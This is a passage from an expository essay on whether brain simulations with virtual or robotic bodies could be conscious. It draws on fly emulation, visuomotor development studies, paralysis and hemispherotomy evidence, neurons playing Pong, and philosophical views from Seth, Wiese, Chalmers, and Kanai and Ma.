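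Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross released the March video on X. A couple of days later the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Futurism quotes Wissner-Gross as saying that the demonstration closed the loop from perception to action for the first time in a whole-brain emulation. BAAIWorm had closed such a loop two years earlier, though with fewer than half of the worm's neurons. In the announcement, which Human Progress reposted, Wissner-Gross also cites 95% accuracy in predicting motor behaviour, but that figure is for Shiu's model without a body.

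*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* says that an uploaded fly should be able to do everything the original could, respond to new situations as the original would have, and let a neuroscientist run experiments whose results hold for the real animal. Eon's fly has a handful of behaviours and largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones. Andregg replied that uploading comes in levels. The essay points out that, by that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, and so is any model that uses anatomical wiring data. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly is not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

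Mineault, writing after the September games, makes two kinds of claim. The technical ones are that a connectome omits much of what a simulation needs, that most of the projects whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and that getting such a loop to work in an intact connectome is still a research problem. The details of the hobby project and Eon's fly support all three claims, which are good reasons to deny that anyone has uploaded a fly.

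Mineault was writing to calm people who feared that programmers were torturing virtual flies, and he also says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His confidence may well be justified, but his technical points do not establish the claim. They show that the simulations are poor copies of flies. A poor copy could in principle still have some experience of its own, and a perfect copy could have none if experience requires living tissue. Concluding that the simulations are not conscious because they lack synaptic strengths requires a theory of what consciousness needs, such as one of those behind the four demands on an isolated brain simulation.

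### From fly wiring to cortex

Shiu hopes to extend this work to mammals, as he discusses in the talk *Towards Embodied, Whole Brain Emulations*, and Eon's next target is a mouse brain. The fly is an unusually good starting point. Mineault notes that fly brains vary little between individuals and that their wiring largely determines what they do. For example, the neurons of a fly's internal compass form a physical ring, and activity moves around it as the fly turns. Learning determines much more of what the mammalian cortex does.

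Learning changes the strength of synapses as well as their number. A rule that sets every strength from a count and one constant would therefore probably work less well in cortex than it did in Shiu's fly, and modellers would have to fit or train more of the missing values. The more they train, the more the sphinx's lesson applies to the result. It also matters where the training happens, because a large trained network between a simulated cortex and its body could make it hard to tell whether the cortex was doing anything useful. The small motor cortex that learned to reach avoids this problem because its transfer function only counts spikes, so the skill had to come from changes in the cortex's own synapses.

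A connectome of an adult mouse's cortex would also contain traces of that mouse's life in a body. If consciousness depends on a body only during development, a sufficiently accurate copy of those connections would not need a virtual body, but synapse counts alone are unlikely to be enough to make such a copy.

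## Living brains and neurons whose loop is cut or altered

No one knows whether a virtual rat or fly has any experience. People certainly do, and other mammals very probably do, so living brains offer a better test of whether experience needs a closed loop. Researchers cannot ethically disconnect a healthy person's brain from the body, so their evidence comes from animals raised with altered feedback, people who are paralysed or dreaming, cortex that surgeons have disconnected to treat epilepsy, and neurons grown on a chip.

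### Growing up with altered feedback

In Held and Hein's 1963 experiment, both kittens saw similar moving scenes, but the one in the cradle could not change what it saw by walking, and it later could not guide its paws by sight. In 1967 the same researchers cut a smaller part of this loop between movement and sight. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* describes how they raised kittens in collars that kept them from seeing the effect of moving their paws independently. These kittens still stretched out their paws towards an approaching surface, like normal kittens, but could not reach for things by sight. General weakness or fear probably does not explain this, because they lacked only the skill for which they had received no feedback.

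Neither experiment showed what had changed in the brain. Alexander Attinger, Bo Wang and Georg Keller looked for the change in mice in 2017, in work that forms a chapter of Attinger (2018), *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex*. They kept young mice in the dark and gave them visual experience in a virtual-reality system. Running moved the scene normally for one group, while the scene moved randomly, regardless of running, for the other. Both groups ran and saw moving scenes, so the main difference was whether running controlled the scene's movement.

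The team then recorded neurons in layer 2/3, near the surface of the primary visual cortex, while briefly breaking the link between running and the scene. In a normal mouse, some excitatory neurons there fire when the scene stops although the mouse is still running. Neuroscientists call this a mismatch response. According to predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly compares its input with its own predictions, it is a prediction error. In the simplest version, the neuron's activity follows

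running speed − speed of visual flow

whenever the result is positive. A mouse that runs at 20 centimetres per second, through a scene that passes at the same speed, gives a result of 0. If the scene freezes, the result jumps to 20 and the neuron fires. The recordings indicate how the subtraction works. Inhibitory neurons that contain the chemical somatostatin normally hold the excitatory neurons back, and when the scene stops, this inhibition briefly lifts.

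The excitatory neurons showed no mismatch responses in mice raised without the normal link between running and visual flow. The responses emerged only after the mice first experienced that link. This makes sense if the cortex has to learn how much inhibition cancels the effect of a given running speed, because random pairings of running and visual flow provide no consistent relationship to learn.

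Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem doubt that mismatch responses are prediction errors. In *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, they showed mice a pattern of moving stripes that the animals did not control. Many neurons still responded to sudden changes in the movement, and running made the responses stronger. The neurons' preferences for certain orientations, and for still or slow patterns, explained the responses well. By the usual criterion, 13% of the neurons would have counted as mismatch neurons, within the 5% to 39% range of earlier studies.

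That criterion compares a running mouse in a closed loop with a stationary mouse watching a replay, so it changes both the running and the loop. Muzzu and Saleem (2023), in *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex*, point out that a mouse running during the replay also responds more strongly than a stationary one. To isolate the effect of the loop, researchers have to compare mice running in both conditions. This criticism concerns what the neurons signal. It largely leaves the effect of upbringing intact, because Attinger's team gave both groups of mice the same test.

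In *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration*, researchers removed the NMDA receptor, which many synapses need in order to change, from the visual cortex of one hemisphere in mice. The neurons there came to respond to running and visual flow much as they do in mice raised without the normal link between the two. Control over the scene therefore probably matters because it changes synapses in the visual cortex.

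There may be a human parallel. *Effects of Matched and Mismatched Visual Flow and Gait Speeds* cites evidence that infants with at least three weeks of crawling experience respond to visual flow more like adults than infants who have never crawled. But the infants weren't assigned to crawl or not, so the difference may instead reflect more mature brains in the crawlers.

### Awareness without movement

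Anaesthetists use drugs that stop nerves from activating skeletal muscles, including those that move the eyes. The drugs do not remove consciousness, and some patients whose anaesthetic failed have later reported hearing voices and feeling pain while they were unable to move. The philosopher Ken Aizawa used such cases against the sensorimotor theory:

1. If perceiving consists in exploring the world through movement, a person who cannot move cannot perceive.
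2. People under complete muscle paralysis can hear and feel.
3. Therefore perceiving does not consist in exploring the world through movement.

Hearing and touch are better test cases than sight, because an image that stays perfectly still on the retina soon fades. This fading shows that eye movement helps cause normal vision, which Aizawa can accept.

Noë answers the problem of paralysis by saying that perceivers need sensorimotor skills, which paralysed people still have. Many can also move their eyes or head, but completely paralysed people cannot, so for them the skills alone have to be enough. O'Regan and Noë's example of a motionless hand around a bottle suggests how a person might use a skill without moving, since the brain stays prepared for what a movement would reveal.

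With this reply, the theory survives but is much less about the body. If being prepared is enough, mastery is a state of the brain, and it depends on a body only during development.

Enactivists can reply that the patient still has a living body. The drugs leave the heart beating, hormones circulating and the brainstem regulating blood pressure. A ventilator breathes for the patient, but brain and body otherwise continue to regulate each other. Aizawa's argument therefore works against a theory that requires movement, but not against Thompson and Cosmelli's claim that consciousness requires a self-sustaining organism.

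Paralysis from drugs is brief, but locked-in syndrome can last for years. It can follow damage to the front of the pons, part of the brainstem (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, 2020). The damage cuts almost every motor pathway, so patients can only blink and move their eyes up and down, but they can hold conversations this way. They are undoubtedly conscious. Some patients lose even these movements, and Bayne and colleagues see every reason to think that they remain conscious, since losing the last means of communication is a small further change.

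### When the senses fail too

A locked-in person still sees and hears, so the input half of the loop remains. Other conditions affect that input. People who go blind can still have visual images, dreams and vivid hallucinations, and something similar happens after hearing loss. Electrical stimulation of the cortex can also produce experiences of sight, sound, touch or the body's interior without the normal sensory pathways. These cases are difficult for a theory that distinguishes seeing from hearing by how movement changes the input. A burst of current does not change with movement in those ways, yet the experience is visual or auditory depending on where in the cortex the current arrives.

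Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome comes closer to cutting both halves of the loop. Inflammation damages the nerves that connect the brain and spinal cord to the rest of the body. In the worst cases, patients cannot move at all and most of their sensory nerves are blocked. They can even lose their brainstem reflexes, so doctors might mistake the condition for brain death. But their brain scans look normal, and recordings of electrical activity show a normal waking pattern or mild slowing. Some patients' brains respond to sounds or spoken instructions. Some who recover remember being vividly conscious, though in an altered state, while completely paralysed.

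Bayne and colleagues also report that many patients have intense hallucinations early in the illness, like those of people in sensory deprivation tanks. Later their sleep-wake cycle breaks down, and recovering patients tend to be confused and have memory gaps. The loss of input may be one cause of this deterioration, but serious illness and weeks in intensive care could also explain it.

At some doses, the anaesthetic ketamine can temporarily block signals from both the outside world and the inside of the body. Surgeons can then operate, but patients may still have vivid and sometimes terrifying experiences. These experiences are a problem for the view that feelings need up-to-date signals about the body's condition, but a smaller one than they seem, because on Seth's theory a brain that receives no signals could still make the inferences that produce feelings.

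Such disconnection is ordinary in dreams. The cortex largely shuts out sensory input, and the brain inhibits the neurons that drive the muscles, yet dreamers seem to themselves to see, walk and talk. Their dreamed movements have no effect on their senses, so the brain itself generates the "feedback".

A sensorimotor theorist could say that dreamers rely on skills they learned while awake. Dreams of people born with paralysed legs test this idea. In 2011 a French group that included the neurologist Isabelle Arnulf published a study of dreams from 15 people with paraplegia. All five who had been paraplegic from birth reported moving their legs voluntarily in dreams. So a person can dream of walking without ever having learned how walking changes sensation. But the dreamers had watched other people walk and had moved through the world in other ways. No one can check whether their dreamed steps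 felt like those of someone who has walked.

### The proposal of islands of awareness

In all these cases, the brain keeps some connection to the body, or can regain one. Bayne and colleagues ask whether consciousness could exist without any. They define an island of awareness as a stream of consciousness that input from the body or the world does not shape and that cannot express itself in movement. They discuss three places where one might occur:

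- Brains outside the body. In 2019 Vrselja and colleagues removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and connected them to a system that supplied oxygen and nutrients. Circulation and many functions of the cells returned for several hours. The brains showed no coordinated electrical activity, but the solution contained a drug that suppresses it. In earlier work, isolated guinea pig brains without such a drug still carried signals across several synapses, and the synapses could change.
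- A disconnected hemisphere. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the connections of a damaged hemisphere and leaving it in the skull with its blood supply.
- Cerebral organoids. These are small three-dimensional structures that researchers grow from human stem cells. They develop some features of an early human brain, including complex waves of activity, without ever having had a body.

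An island of awareness would refute any theory on which consciousness requires current interaction between the senses and movement. It would be weaker evidence against the view that consciousness requires a living organism, because a disconnected hemisphere still shares blood, hormones and temperature with the rest of the patient. If the pig brains had woken, Thompson and Cosmelli could also have said that the machine supplying the brains was acting as a substitute body.

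Researchers looking for an island of consciousness need a sign of consciousness that does not depend on behaviour. Bayne and colleagues suggest the perturbational complexity index. A magnetic pulse stimulates the cortex, electrodes on the scalp record the response, and a program calculates how complex the response is. The index has been high in people who were dreaming or under ketamine and who later described what they had experienced.

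*Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020), an objection published in *Trends in Neurosciences*, questions whether we can learn anything about subjective experience from a measure of complexity. The objection is especially strong for tissue without a body, because researchers have validated the index on people with living bodies, all of whom could report their experiences at some point. Applying the index to such tissue assumes that the body makes no difference, which is the point in dispute.

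### Slow waves in disconnected human cortex

Hemispherotomy offers the most direct evidence so far. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2025) compares recordings of ten awake children before surgery and 7 to 35 months after it. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large area at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The team removed all stretches of the recordings that contained epileptic activity.

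The main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the strength of brain waves falls as their frequency rises. If P is power, f is frequency and β is the exponent, then roughly

P(f) ∝ f^β

With an exponent of −1, waves at 10 cycles per second have a tenth of the power of waves at 1 cycle per second. With −2 they have a hundredth, and with −3 a thousandth. A more negative exponent means slow waves carry a larger share of the power, as they do in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics.

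After surgery, the exponent of the disconnected cortex became more negative in all ten children, while that of the connected side did not change significantly. Colombo and colleagues compared these values with those of 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during a daytime recording. The connected side fell within the waking range, while the disconnected side lay between the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, in which vivid dreams are less common. In nine of the ten children, the disconnected side was outside the waking range. Part of the cortex had thus stayed in a sleep-like state while the child was awake, in some cases for almost three years.

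The state differed from ordinary sleep in that the slow waves were smaller and longer than a sleeping child's and came without spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus. Colombo and colleagues conclude cautiously that awareness in the disconnected cortex is probably absent or reduced. However, slow waves do not guarantee unconsciousness. People woken from non-REM sleep report a dream between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the study, and people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be awake and conscious with strong slow waves.

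By contrast, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) found organised networks in brain scans of disconnected hemispheres, though the overall pattern resembled that of minimally conscious patients (*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*). Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 people after the operation (*Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*). In eight of them, the disconnected hemisphere was intact enough for the researchers to look for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember.

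The regions of this network still rose and fell together in activity, much as they did in 24 healthy people. Other regions normally tend to be less active when the network is more active, but this pattern had weakened. Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues note that it can persist in coma, deep sleep and anaesthesia. They also note that psychedelic drugs can disrupt it during vivid experiences, so it may not even be necessary. The slow waves are therefore the better evidence, and they count against an island of awareness in these patients.

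### The missing arousal signals

A hemispherotomy disconnects cortex from the body, but it also cuts the pathways through which the brainstem and thalamus keep the cortex awake. In healthy people, the brainstem produces the slow waves of sleep by reducing these arousal signals. The operation could therefore cause slow waves and a loss of consciousness in the disconnected cortex even if the body had no direct role in consciousness.

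The children's connected hemispheres help to narrow down the cause. They had lost all their links to the opposite hemisphere but kept those to the brainstem and thalamus, and they did not slow significantly. A comparison with the other conditions points the same way:

| Condition | Movement | Input from the senses | Arousal signals to the cortex | Evidence about awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in syndrome | Eyes only, or none | Present | Present | Patients communicate |
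| Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome | None | Mostly blocked | Present | Some patients remember it |
| Dreaming | Mostly inhibited | Mostly shut out | Present but altered | People report dreams on waking |
| Disconnected hemisphere | None | None, except smell in some patients | Absent | Slow waves suggest little or none |

Nobody has tested cortex that receives arousal signals but has no connection to a body. Bayne and colleagues suggest that electrical or chemical stimulation might replace the missing signals in disconnected cortex. If stimulation restored complex, wake-like activity, the arousal signals would look like a replaceable cause, just as a cigarette can start a forest fire in place of lightning. They also consider whether activity below the cortex is part of the physical basis of consciousness. If it is, the right stimulation might produce wake-like electrical activity in the disconnected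 hemisphere without making it conscious, although a whole brain kept alive outside the body could still be conscious.

Modellers already supply such input to cortical simulations by hand, as random spikes and constant currents. They can raise or lower this input without changing the model's link to a body, which surgeons cannot do. Such an experiment would show how arousal and bodily feedback each affect the model's activity, but not whether the model is conscious.

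### Neurons on a chip that play Pong

Living neurons can also have a closed loop without a brain or a normal body. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, grew roughly a million cortical cells, from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on a chip with 26,000 electrodes. They connected the cells to a version of Pong without an opponent. Each cycle took 10 milliseconds:

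1. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells. The choice of electrode signalled where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the rate, from 4 to 40 pulses per second, signalled how near it was.
2. The chip counted spikes in two motor regions. More activity in one moved the paddle up, and more in the other moved it down.
3. If the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered a brief, regular burst. If it missed, the cells received four seconds of random stimulation, followed by a pause, and the ball set off in a new direction.

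The feedback was based on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make their input more predictable. If the theory is right, the cells should change their activity to avoid the random stimulation. The team compared the first 5 minutes of play with the next 15 over 399 sessions. Both the mouse and the human cells hit the ball more times in a row in the later period. Three controls did not improve: chips without cells, cells that moved the paddle but received no stimulation, and a computer that moved the paddle at random. The human cells did worse than the chips without cells at first and better later. The improvement did not carry over reliably from one day to the next.

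A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. One group of cultures received the usual stimulation after hits and misses. Another received silence after a miss and no special signal after a hit. For the third group, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. Only the first group improved significantly over a session, though the second did better than the third.

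The methods section of Kagan and colleagues' paper suggests that the loop was closed in the third condition, which they call open loop. The cells still received the ball's position relative to the paddle, so moving the paddle changed which electrode stimulated them, which meets the intervention test for a closed loop. The condition lacked only a special consequence for hitting or missing. The cells that received no stimulation did have an open loop, but they also had no input from which to learn.

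The experiment therefore supports the claim that these cells need consequences to learn, but it does not isolate the contribution of the loop. To do so, the team would have to play one culture's stimulation to another culture that has no control over it. Kagan and colleagues propose testing stimulation that does not depend on the game, as well as longer delays.

The word "sentience" in the paper's title caused an argument. Thirty researchers signed *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which defends the widespread criticism of the paper and disputes its claim of intelligent and sentient behaviour. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the results showed "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". The NESS, a sceptics' organisation, wrote in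 a 2022 post that Pong is only one of many ways to picture the signals going into and out of the chip.

Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had used "sentience" in a modest, technical sense. The original paper defines it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. By that definition, the simulated cortex that learned to hit a ball with a racket would be sentient too, and so would many simple learning programs. The definition is clear, but meeting it has no bearing on whether the cells feel anything. Most readers take the word to mean feeling, so the critics are right that the original paper's title was misleading.

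The cultures are still a useful case for theories of embodiment because they are living cells in a closed loop that does not keep them alive. An incubator and a technician do that, regardless of how the game goes. If consciousness requires regulating a body, as some theories hold, playing the game would not make the cells conscious.

### Development, continuing causes and constitution

There is good evidence that controlling its input during development shapes what a brain can do. The evidence that a brain needs such control to have any experience is much weaker. The passive kittens and the mice in the random scene lost a skill or a type of neural response, but there is no sign that they stopped seeing. They also had many other loops, since they fed themselves, moved their limbs and felt the results. No experiment has raised an animal without any loop. Organoids come closest, and nobody has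 shown that they are conscious.

The body seems less important for sustaining consciousness in an adult than embodiment theories might suggest. People can remain conscious for years after losing the ability to move, and for at least a while after losing most sensory input. Arousal signals may be indispensable, but they come from the brainstem, and a simulation might be able to generate them without a body. No one knows how long a brain could stay conscious if every other input stopped.

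The evidence counts most heavily against the idea that experience consists partly in current movement. People still have experiences while paralysed or dreaming, so defenders of this idea can fall back only on skills that a brain can store and use on its own. These cases don't count against the idea that a living body is part of experience, since every paralysed patient and every dreamer had one. Testing that idea would require an island of awareness in a brain without a living body, and even then enactivists could dispute the role of the machine that kept the brain alive.

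All the adults whose awareness survived had brains that developed in a body they could move and feel. Even those born with paralysed legs had learned to control other parts of their bodies. Locked-in patients therefore do not show that a cortical model built from scratch could be conscious without a body, because the model has no such past and consciousness might depend on having a body during development.

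A model copied from an adult brain might inherit that brain's past without having lived it. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, whereas an emulation would find the trace of the memory or report that there was none. Sensorimotor skills should also carry over, along with the synapses that store them.

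Such a copy is a long way off, because researchers cannot yet record every neuron in a mammal's brain to find what a connectome omits. A copy of the cortex alone would also be as isolated as a disconnected hemisphere. Unless the modellers added arousal signals, it would most likely produce slow waves like those of deep sleep, no matter how much life in a body had shaped its synapses.

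## Whether a simulated or robotic body meets the theories' demands

A cortical model in a virtual or robotic body has something that an isolated model lacks, because its output can affect its later input. The case for thinking that this satisfies embodiment theories has the same form for each of the four demands:

1. According to the theory, consciousness requires some feature X.
2. An isolated cortical simulation lacks X.
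3. Connecting the simulation to a body supplies X.
4. Therefore the connected simulation meets the theory's demand.

The conclusion is modest because X may be necessary without being sufficient. A model that gained X could still be unconscious for some other reason, such as a lack of arousal signals. The grounds for the first premise differ by theory, and the second premise is true of the isolated models of mouse cortex. Most of the difficulty is in the third premise, because a "body" can be physical or simulated, and it may only sense and move or also have to keep itself going.

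| | Only senses and moves | Must also keep itself going |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A robot that people charge and repair | A living mouse |
| Simulated | The virtual rat | A virtual animal with a simulated metabolism |

Moving a cortical model from a virtual body to a robot at least partly answers the objection that a virtual mouse is "only a simulation", which concerns the difference between the rows of this table. It doesn't address the objection that the mouse has nothing at stake, which concerns the difference between the columns.

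### A brain in a vat and a brain in a program

The philosopher Wanja Wiese suggests that a simulated brain in a simulated body might differ from a real brain in a real body. His university, Ruhr University Bochum (2024), quotes his view that conscious living beings have features, described by the free energy principle, that computer simulations lack but artificial systems could have in principle.

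The principle applies to systems that stay distinct from their surroundings. It separates a system's internal states from the external states of the world, and the two affect each other only through sensory and active states. A system that lasts must spend most of its time in the few states typical of its kind, as people keep a body temperature near 37 °C. The surprisal of a state with probability p is −ln p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 13.8 for one in a million. Organisms stay alive by keeping surprisal low. According to the principle, one can also describe this process as inference, with the internal states encoding an estimate of what is outside.

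Wiese assumes that certain computations are enough for consciousness in a living organism. A machine might need the same computations and something more. To find out what, he lists four features that conscious organisms share and most computers lack:

- Implementation: the hardware strongly shapes the computations, much as a violin's body shapes its sound.
- Energy: the computations use little energy.
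- Causal flow: the physical parts that carry the computation affect one another in the same pattern as the states they stand for.
- Existence: the system continues to exist partly because it performs the computations.

Wiese does not think a conscious machine would need to meet the first two conditions. Very different animals are probably conscious, so hardware details seem not to matter much, and it is hard to see why an inefficient machine could not have experiences. The existence condition fits the intuition that consciousness is connected with life, but he thinks it needs more justification than he can give. He considers causal flow the best candidate.

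In a mouse, a light receptor acts on the next cell in the retina. In an ordinary computer that runs a virtual mouse, one memory location holds the state of the virtual receptor and another holds the voltage of the virtual cell. The processor reads the first value, uses it to calculate the second and writes the result, so neither location acts directly on the other. Every other interaction in the virtual world works the same way.

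Wiese connects this with the brain in a vat. Following Ned Block, he likens such a brain to an amputee who has lost the rest of the body. Surgeons could in principle return it to a body without changing its internal structure, and the same is true of a brain made of silicon chips. He therefore counts both as limiting cases of an embodied individual. The part of a computer that simulates a brain in a simulated world is different, because no one could cut it out and plug it into a robot. An engineer could copy the program to the robot's computer, but the original hardware would stay behind.

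Wiese cares about this difference because being conscious doesn't depend on an observer's point of view. If two virtual characters play chess, a real game takes place, and someone outside the simulation can join in. But a virtual storm makes only virtual people wet. If consciousness were like wetness, a virtual mouse would be conscious from inside the simulation and unconscious from outside, which makes little sense. Wiese therefore asks whether the hardware running the virtual mouse could interact with our world as it does with the virtual one. He admits that he has no decisive argument against the view that copying the program would be enough for consciousness.

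A system can pass Wiese's test of detachability and still have the wrong causal flow. On the Neurorobotics Platform, the simulators for neurons and body can run on separate machines, so an engineer could disconnect the machine that runs the neurons from the virtual mouse and connect it to a robot. Inside that machine, the simulated neurons would still affect each other only through a processor. If causal flow is what matters, the robot does not help, and the engineer would have to change the computer. Wiese allows that computers without separate memory and processors might meet the condition. Neuromorphic chips come closer to meeting it, although in many of them one circuit updates a large number of neurons in turn.

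It is also unclear why an intermediary should prevent experience. Signals in a brain have intermediaries too, such as the transmitter molecules that cross a synapse. A computer does differ in physical structure, since the same few processors handle every interaction, but the comparison with chess and storms does not explain why consciousness would depend on that difference.

### Only living things

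In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues for a more demanding view. He uses "biological naturalism" to mean that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

Seth argues that simulating a process is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if the process is a computation. A simulated digestive system digests nothing, because digestion involves actual food. A simulated brain would therefore be certain to have experiences only if computation is enough for experience, which computational functionalists believe and Seth doubts.

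A well-known argument for the functionalist side, which the philosopher David Chalmers developed, goes as follows:

1. Surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a silicon part that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. This seems unlikely to affect the person's consciousness.
2. They continue until the whole brain is silicon. The person behaves as before, because every part does what its predecessor did.
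3. If consciousness had faded along the way, the person would have gone on describing vivid experiences while losing them, which is hard to believe.
4. Therefore a silicon brain with the same organisation would be conscious.

Block objects that the argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on the brain's material, it would change as silicon parts replaced neurons, whether or not the person noticed. Seth also questions whether anyone could make such parts. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's signalling chemicals, passes freely through cell membranes, so silicon parts would need to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some spikes also seem to protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of harmful molecules, a function that would be lost if a silicon part only passed on the spikes.

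Seth bases his positive case on self-production. Each neuron continually rebuilds itself, which affects when it fires. A computer or a car factory turns inputs into outputs but does not produce itself. He argues that what a living system does cannot be separated from what it is. He concludes that the brain's regulation of the body, from which he thinks feelings arise, extends down into the chemistry of single cells, and that the material matters at every level.

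If this is right, a robot has no advantage over a virtual mouse, since neither is alive. Seth does think that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more brain-like or life-like. The physiological details are good evidence that a silicon neuron would be extremely hard to build, but weaker evidence that the missing chemistry contributes to experience. A modeller could also add nitric oxide to a simulation, though this would take a lot of computing time. Seth presents these details only as grounds for doubting functionalism, and they do support that doubt.

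Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, hold that experience is fundamental to reality and that a self-producing living body is the necessary physical sign of an individual subject. On this account, no simulation could be conscious, whatever body it had. They defend the account as simpler than the view that matter gives rise to mind, but they give readers who reject it no separate reason to think that a body must be alive.

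### Virtual bodies as real ones

Chalmers argued in a 2022 book that virtual worlds can be as real as physical ones. Inside a simulation, a virtual storm does what storms do, such as soaking virtual people. He credits the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter with observing that whether we recognise a simulated hurricane as a hurricane depends on whether we are inside the simulation. On Chalmers's view, a virtual mouse has a real body made of data.

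Seth replies that a virtual storm can feel wet to a virtual person only if computation is enough for experience, which is the point in dispute. He is right about the feeling, but his reply does not affect Chalmers's other claim, which is about causes. A virtual mouse can pass the intervention test whether or not it feels anything, so a virtual body can satisfy a theory that requires only lawful interaction between a brain and a body.

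Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, develop a more exact reply. They agree that a computer does not become conscious because someone describes it as running a brain, and they distinguish four ways in which a machine can be related to a brain:

- Simulation: an observer interprets the machine's states as states of the brain.
- Implementation: the machine's physical states follow the steps of the brain's computation for all the relevant inputs, and not just in one recorded run.
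- Intrinsic realisation: the machine implements the computation, and the states in question make a real difference to how it behaves, instead of being groupings that an observer chose.
- Duplication: the machine also has the brain's physical make-up.

According to intrinsic computational functionalism, if consciousness is computational, it requires intrinsic realisation and does not require duplication.

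One of their examples shows how much this asks for. Two switches, x and y, are each either 0 or 1, and the system receives an input u:

- x(t+1) = y(t)
- y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t)

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two terms is 1, and otherwise 0. The output is x. If both switches start at 0 and the input is 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. A table that lists the right output for every possible series of inputs would produce the same sequence. If a researcher forces y to 0 just after the first step, the switches instead give 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The researcher cannot make the corresponding change to the table, because it contains no y. The table therefore does not realise the switches' internal organisation, although it matches their output for every input.

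This resembles the intervention test for a closed loop, applied to the inside of a system. Kanai and Ma extend the idea to the body. If a theory holds that experience consists partly in the body and its surroundings, a machine must realise the whole system of brain, body and world. It may do so with a virtual body in a virtual world. They prove that if conscious properties depend only on intrinsic organisation of this kind, any system that realises the same organisation has the same conscious properties. The proof is short, and they acknowledge that the result depends almost entirely on the assumption and the definitions.

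This reply does little to show that existing simulations meet the theories' demands. Neither a game paddle whose position is a single number nor a forelimb with eight muscles has the organisation of a mouse's body. If experience consists partly in hormones and blood flow, the program must also accurately simulate them and their effects on the neurons. A recording of a body is not enough, because it cannot react to the neurons.

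Kanai and Ma ask anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious to say which relevant structure it lacks. Seth answers that it lacks the continual production of its own material parts. Kanai and Ma would then ask what self-production does for consciousness that another medium could not do, a fair question that nobody has convincingly answered. But they acknowledge that they have not shown that consciousness is a matter of organisation. They also leave open which level of organisation counts. A computer running a virtual mouse, for example, has one organisation in its circuits and another in the virtual neurons.

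### What a working vat would need

The dispute over physical and simulated bodies leaves open what a body has to do. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, approach this by working out what equipment would keep a brain alive and functioning normally in a vat:

1. A fluid must cushion the brain and carry away its waste.
2. A circulation system must deliver more blood wherever neurons become active. It has to respond at once, because what each region needs depends on what its neurons have just done. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but accounts for about 20% of the energy from the oxygen that the body uses.
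3. The brain must be able to adjust its own supply of glucose. Normally, active regions take more from the blood nearby, and the brain can also raise the level throughout the blood by triggering the release of hormones such as cortisol. The cortisol then acts back on the brain.
4. Stimulators must give every sensory nerve fibre the signals it would normally receive. Those for the optic nerve have to keep in step with every eye movement that the brain commands, and none of them may upset the systems that keep the brain alive.

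Cosmelli and Thompson count a working vat as a surrogate body because the brain and the equipment must regulate each other at every stage. They say this body must regulate the matter and energy that flow through it to maintain itself, and regulate its own sensory and motor exchanges with the outside world.

Wiese treats the brain in a vat as embodied, or nearly so, because it could return to a body, while Cosmelli and Thompson do so because a vat that worked would itself be a body.

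A program doesn't need glucose, but the two requirements still specify the kind of body enactivists have in mind. The virtual rat partly meets the second requirement, within its virtual surroundings. None of the virtual mammals, flies or robots in the embodied studies comes close to meeting the first. The million-neuron mouse, for instance, could push its joystick indefinitely without needing food or rest.

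### Beyond the closed loop

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a researcher in artificial life and enactive cognitive science, made a similar point about robots in 2003. Roboticists had by then built many machines with bodies and closed sensorimotor loops, which older AI programs had lacked. Di Paolo argued that this was not enough, because no outcome was better or worse for the robot itself. For example, a robot that steers towards a light will steer away from it if someone swaps its left and right light sensors. Its sensorimotor loop stays closed, and only the engineer has a reason to call the new behaviour a failure.

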